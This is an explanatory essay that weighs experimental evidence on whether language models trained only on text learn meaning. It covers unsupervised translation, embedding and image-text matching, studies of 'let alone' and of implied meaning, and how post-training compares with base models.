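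Unsupervised systems have therefore matched older ordinary systems but not the best ones of their own time. Today's large language models translate very well, but this doesn't test Bender and Koller's claim, because the models' training text contains translations. In 2023, Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training data of Google's PaLM model. Still, if unmatched text contained no information about which words correspond, the unsupervised systems should have failed completely.

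More recent work has come close to perfect matches between different models of the same language. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used pairs of models that each turn a passage of text into a single vector. They collected vectors for a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other, then trained a network to translate between the two spaces. They trained a second network to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and trained the first to produce translations that the second would misclassify as genuine. They also trained the first network to preserve the distances between vectors and to recover each original vector after translating it to the other space and back.

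For a new passage, the translated vector was usually closer to the right vector than to any of about 8,000 others. Between models built on different underlying networks, this happened 82–100% of the time. It happened much less often for medical records, in one case only 1% of the time. The method needs a lot of data. In one test, using only 10,000 vectors from one model reduced the method's accuracy from 92% to 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several attempts.

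They also translated to and from CLIP, which learned from captioned images, with accuracy ranging from 0 to 72% on passages of text. The text experiments show that structure can be enough to find a map between two sets of representations. But both sides of that map are language, so an octopus that could translate perfectly between English and French still wouldn't know what a coconut was.

### Matching words with pictures

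Bender and Koller's photograph case requires a map from language to something else. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted a small version of it. For each of ten classes of object, such as cats, frogs, ships and trucks, they averaged an image model's vectors and, separately, a language model's vectors for the name. They then looked for the matching between the two sets of averages with the smallest total mismatch in distances, as in the colour example. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 possible matchings.

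The best image model got 80% of the matches right on one collection of pictures and 100% on another; chance would give 10% on either. Six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles. A method that could only distinguish animals from vehicles, and guessed within each group, would average 20%, so the models must share more structure than that division.

In this test, people had already sorted the pictures into classes. Schnaus and colleagues also had a program group the pictures by similarity, then matched the groups to the ten names. The best pair of models labelled 51.1% of the pictures correctly, and the others labelled fewer. For larger sets of classes, the researchers used the known answers to pick classes that would match well. Those results show that well-matched sets exist, but a learner without the answers wouldn't know which classes to pick. Schnaus and colleagues also doubt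 that the method could work for abstract expressions such as "freedom of speech".

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports a newer method that matches individual captions with pictures. On average, 15.4% of the wrong candidates were closer than the right one, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pairs. The method labelled 47.4% of pictures correctly when there were ten classes. With 100 classes, the right label was among its top five for 26.5% of the pictures in one collection and 30.1% in another, compared with 5% for guessing.

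These results are much better than chance but still far too poor to rely on. They also overstate what an octopus could do. The language models that Schnaus and colleagues used were post-trained on more than a billion pairs of related sentences, including captions for the same photograph. The models were therefore trained on information about which descriptions belonged together, which came from people who had seen the photographs. The octopus gets no such information, although it might guess that messages sent close together are often about the same thing.

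Pairing training examples may matter a great deal. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that models of two kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds depict one world and the training pairs up examples that show the same state of it. Even when these conditions hold, someone still has to find the rotation to align the two representations. They trained a text model with 109 million parameters using such pairs, and it matched image models better than language models 660 times its size did. They conclude that next-token prediction is a very inefficient way to get such a match.

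The experiments suggest that the octopus, if given a large pile of uncaptioned photographs of the islands, could match words to kinds of things better than chance, but would make many mistakes. Bender and Koller were therefore wrong that such data contain no information about what the words refer to. But without the photographs, the octopus has nothing to match the words with, so the experiments don't refute the narrower claim that text alone doesn't determine the link between words and the world.

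### What text conveys least well

Similarity scores show how much two structures agree but not where they differ. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models. Some scales, such as how pleasant a word is, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how strongly people experience something by sight or smell, or by acting with a body part such as the hand or foot.

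The models' ratings matched people's most closely on the scales that don't involve the senses, less closely on the sensory scales, and least closely on the scales about action. Models also trained on images matched people's ratings more closely on scales related to vision. This would be expected if text contains a lot of information about whether people like something and less about how it feels to act on it, for example by kicking it.

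However, all of these models had post-training and gave ratings on request, so inaccurate ratings might reflect how a model answers questionnaires rather than what its vectors encode. Accurate ratings are also limited evidence, since a model can rate roses as strongly connected with smell without having any information about how roses smell.

Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that people born blind learn a good deal from language about what animals look like. Their knowledge mostly agrees with that of sighted people, though it agrees least on colour. This is compatible with Abdou and colleagues' finding that text carries the arrangement of colours, because knowing that orange is between red and yellow doesn't tell anyone which animals are orange. Writers also seldom mention a colour that they can expect their readers to know. People born blind have come across far less text than a language model.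 They have also probably touched and heard some animals, so it is hard to say how much of this knowledge came from language alone.

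## What text-only training achieves and what later training adds

Bender and Koller's claim concerns models trained only to predict text, and hardly any model in use today fits that description. In its June 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic describes a training mix of public internet text, other datasets and synthetic (program-generated) data. The document also has a section on crowd workers, whom AI companies pay for jobs such as rating a model's answers. Anthropic reports top scores for Mythos 5 in coding, reasoning, vision and long autonomous tasks.

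Cheng and Cotterell think the sceptics are partly vindicated because the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. But developers add other training because it makes a better product, and that doesn't show that text prediction taught the model no meaning. A good answer from Fable 5 doesn't show that text prediction was enough, either. Evidence about the 2020 claim has to come from *base models*, which have finished text prediction but have had no post-training.

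### What the later stages supply

Laboratories don't publish full recipes, but the main ingredients are well known.

| What the model receives | What training does with it | More than form, on Bender and Koller's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | The model learns to predict the sample answers | Unclear |
| Human ratings | Answers that people prefer become more probable | Yes, as far as ratings reflect what people want |
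| Results of running code | Programs that pass their tests become more probable | Yes |
| Checked proofs | Proofs that a checking program accepts become more probable | Probably |
| Images with text | The model learns to predict text from pictures | Yes |
| Tool use | The model issues commands and receives the results | Yes, if training rewards what the commands achieve |

It is unclear whether training on example conversations counts as training on text alone. The model is still only predicting strings, but somebody has matched each request with a reply that satisfies it, which makes an example conversation much like an item from the labelled tasks that Bender and Koller exclude from their argument.

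Bender and Koller's Java learner never saw a program run. A proof checker is a running program, but it only checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules about symbols. When a model uses tools, search results and error messages usually reach it as text, but tool use adds a connection between that text and the model's own command, which produced it.

### Whether web text is pure form

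Most of these ingredients have counterparts in text on the web. On a help forum, someone asks a question, gets several answers and reports that the second one worked, which amounts to a human rating. Programmers post commands along with their output. Captions give a text-only model words that somebody chose while looking at a photograph, although the model doesn't get the photograph itself. Transcripts record what people said to each other, and some note who was pointing at what.

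As with unit tests, the difficulty is whether such records count as grounding or as form. If they count as grounding, no model trained on the web has learned from form alone, and the 2020 claim applies only to an imaginary learner. The claim is more interesting if the records count as form, because real models can then be evidence against it.

Web text lacks feedback on the model's own writing. A model that reads a forum learns that someone else's answer worked. In post-training, its own answer succeeds or fails, and the training changes its weights accordingly. This feedback is the part of post-training that addresses Michael's worry about learners who only watch.

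Synthetic data also makes text-only training harder to separate from later training. If a post-trained model wrote some of the text, a new model that predicts this text learns indirectly from the ratings and test results that shaped the first one. Recent base models may therefore be worse evidence about the 2020 claim than older ones. GPT-3 is better evidence than any model from 2026 because OpenAI trained it before chatbot writing was common on the web.

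### Three plus five

GPT-2 failed in all five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller held that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Shortly before Bender and Koller presented their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no post-training. GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic when its prompt contained a few worked examples.

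*Imitating Imitation* reports that GPT-3 scored 94.2% on 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems. OpenAI found only two of the problems with their answers in the training data. A search can miss problems written in an unusual way, but it can hardly have missed the more than 1,800 that GPT-3 answered correctly. GPT-3 did worse with longer numbers, so it had not learned a fully general procedure, but Bender and Koller's example, three plus five, is simpler than the three-digit problems it solved.

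They had described arithmetic as an external world into which a system must interpret language, so replying that GPT-3 had only learned relations among numerals would conflict with their own description. By that description, GPT-3 partly learned to interpret language into an external world by predicting text. But arithmetic is the easiest such world to learn from text, because written sums are assertions of equality and the language of sums is strongly transparent. GPT-3's success with it is therefore little evidence about whether a model can learn from text what words for physical objects, such as "coconut", mean.

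### The bear and the catapult

GPT-3 gave better advice about the bear than GPT-2, but only after some effort by Gwern Branwen. A person who tries several prompts and keeps the best reply is supplying some of the judgement. In 2020 GPT-3 gave good completions to 71 of the 157 prompts about everyday situations in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), gave flawed answers to 16 and failed on 70. It worked out how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined. A later version got the frogs wrong and succeeded on only half of the 80 prompts its testers gave it in 2022.

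Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and clear instructions for building a catapult. This refutes any prediction that a computer program couldn't do so, but it doesn't test the original prediction, because these chatbots have had all the training in the table above. A fair test would give A's request to a base model a hundred times, keep every reply, and count those that might have helped her. It would also compare the result with replies from people who, like most people, have only read about bears.

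Someone could test a model's catapult design by checking whether the machine works. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) describes a simulator in which a language model is given a goal and a list of parts, such as springs, hinges, weights and containers, and writes a program for attaching them. The simulator then builds the machine and records what breaks and where any projectile goes. This is a much stricter test than whether A is satisfied with "Cool idea, great job!" A model can also use the results to revise its design, but it is then no longer learning from text alone, so the relevant design would be a base model's first one. Copying would be less of a problem than with written instructions, because the web has many descriptions of catapults but far fewer in this simulator's notation.

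### Learning what "let alone" means

Better evidence comes from tests built for base models. Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock would be harder to lift. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on "let alone" and three similar phrases, "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". All four are rare, and "let alone" appears about three times per million tokens in the training text of Pythia-12B, one of the models tested.

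After the sentence about rocks, they compared the probabilities of two continuations, "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and the same sentence with "harder". A model might favour "easier" just because it is true of rocks. So they measured the preference again with "or" in place of "let alone", since "or" implies nothing about which rock is harder to lift. If D is the preference

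D = log p("easier" sentence) − log p("harder" sentence)

then a model gets the item right when D is larger after "let alone" than after "or". Suppose "easier" is twice as probable as "harder" after "or" and three times as probable after "let alone". The model is right, because the phrase itself has shifted the odds.

With one exception, models with fewer than about 400 million parameters did no better than chance, however much text they were trained on. Most of the larger models beat chance, and a few scored over 90%. Even the smallest models did well on the grammar of the phrases. They had learned, for example, that "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is odd because it lacks a negative.

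Scivetti and colleagues also tested Pythia-12B at 19 points during its training. Its grammar score peaked long before its meaning score. The gains in meaning were unrelated to the gains in grammar but correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on a test of physical relations. By the end of training, the model could also handle sentences that conflict with common sense. For example, after "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", it was more likely to continue that huge rocks are easier to lift.

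Here a text-only model has clearly acquired part of a standing meaning, and its knowledge of rocks can't explain this. The scoring is generous, since any shift in the right direction counts, however small. Scivetti and colleagues point out that the tests of grammar and meaning differ in kind, so some of the delay may reflect harder questions. But the training objective also gives reason to expect late learning. Knowing the grammar of "let alone" helps a model predict the next few words every time the phrase appears, while knowing what the phrase implies helps only when a later sentence depends on that implication.

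The models trained on about as much text as a person encounters while growing up all failed the tests of meaning. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that people need less text because they have bodies and goals and learn language with other people. This is plausible and fits the studies of toddlers that Bender and Koller cited. However, models trained on so little text are usually small as well, and the small models in this study failed even with far more text. When the researchers analysed model size and amount of training text together, only size had a clear effect.

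### The same models before and after post-training

Post-training ought to matter most for understanding communicative intent. Suppose Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers, "I have to work." *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 exchanges like this, checking whether they gave the right continuation, in this case "which means no", a higher probability than "which means yes". People averaged 86%, and guessing would give 50%.

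The base models of the time scored between 51% and 61%, with GPT-3 at 57.7%. The one model with extra training on dialogue did no better, at 53.4%. OpenAI's models trained on examples that each had their own instruction scored 71–72%, and GPT-4 scored 82%. Ruis and colleagues concluded that text prediction had not yet produced this ability, although much larger models might have it.

Base models have since caught up with those instruction-trained ones, and without being larger. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test on newer models:

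| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2022 test) | 175 billion | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 75.5% |

The improvement might come from more and better text, from instructions and model-written answers in the training mix, or from copies of the test, which has been public for years. The comparison shows that a model can do fairly well on the test without a separate stage of training on ratings, but it doesn't show that ordinary human writing was enough.

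Yu and colleagues also built a harder test. In one example, someone asks a coworker, "Are you going to the gym?" The reply is either a plain yes with an explanation or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model being tested has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and the same models generally scored 8 or more after training on human preferences. In direct comparisons for the smallest OLMo 2, the preference-trained version won 89% of the time.

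Those gains are hard to interpret. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, which three of the researchers then checked, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. The standard for a good answer therefore came from post-trained chatbots, and post-training teaches a model to write in their style. People who marked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4.1, but they too may have preferred a tidy explanation to a rambling one with the same insight. Training on example answers alone didn't always help. The largest OLMo 2 base model won 57% of comparisons against the version trained this way.

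A smaller comparison in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) had mixed results. Base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows, but the instruction-trained versions were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences involving mathematics. The paper attributes the difference to what the models were trained on at each stage.

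### Drawing out or adding

These results could mean that post-training mostly draws out what prediction had already taught, or that it supplies a link to what people intend, which text lacks. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the name of the training method can't settle such a question, which depends on whether training makes reachable behaviour more likely or extends what the model can reach.

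One way to find out is to let the base model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average will usually fail on the first try, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence from mathematics and similar tasks. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models given enough attempts often catch up with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which favours the view that this training makes existing abilities more reliable rather than adding new ones. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found the same year that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine two functions, *f* and *g*, after they had learned each separately but had never been shown *f*(*g*(*x*)).

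Qu thinks both results are right because the starting points differed. Reinforcement learning makes whole solutions more common if the base model sometimes produces them, but it has nothing to reward if the model has all the pieces and never puts them together. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that could reliably carry out every step learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never combined the steps, and a modest number of worked examples of the combination fixed this. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related limit. When rewards depend only on the final answer, the number of rewards needed to improve much on the base model can, in the worst case, grow exponentially.

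Repeated attempts are no use for testing a model on Juan's "I have to work", because five coin tosses would include the right answer 97% of the time. They would work better for the explanations about the gym, if judges looked only for the right intention and not at style. The best evidence about intent comes from Ruis and colleagues' prompts, in which five solved examples raised GPT-3's score from 57.7% to 68.7% without changing its weights. Five examples can show a model what the task is, but they can hardly teach it how people turn down invitations, so the model must already have had much of that ability.

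The amount of information in human ratings also supports the first reading, at least for standing meaning. Suppose people compare 300,000 pairs of answers. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so together they carry less than 40 kilobytes, too little to store a decent dictionary. So most of whatever a finished chatbot has learned about the meanings of tens of thousands of words did not come from ratings.

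A small amount of information can still matter if it is of the right kind. Given "Can you help me write to my landlord?", a base model may continue with three more questions, as if listing forum posts, while a post-trained one starts on the letter. The base model may already represent what the person wants but not have been trained to act on it. Researchers could test this by training probes to detect the speaker's intent in the vectors of both versions of a model, then intervening on what the probes find. If the base model's vectors encode the intent equally well, post-training has changed what the model does with it. The studies above compare only outputs, so they can't show whether post-training taught the model to represent intent or only to act on it.

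Ratings also can't supply every kind of link. If A rated the octopus's messages, he could learn to send "blick" when she wanted to hear it without knowing whether it meant wet weather or dry. He could learn that from pictures of the island, but they wouldn't show him what A wanted. A finished chatbot has usually been trained on both ratings and images, so comparing it with its base model can't separate their effects.
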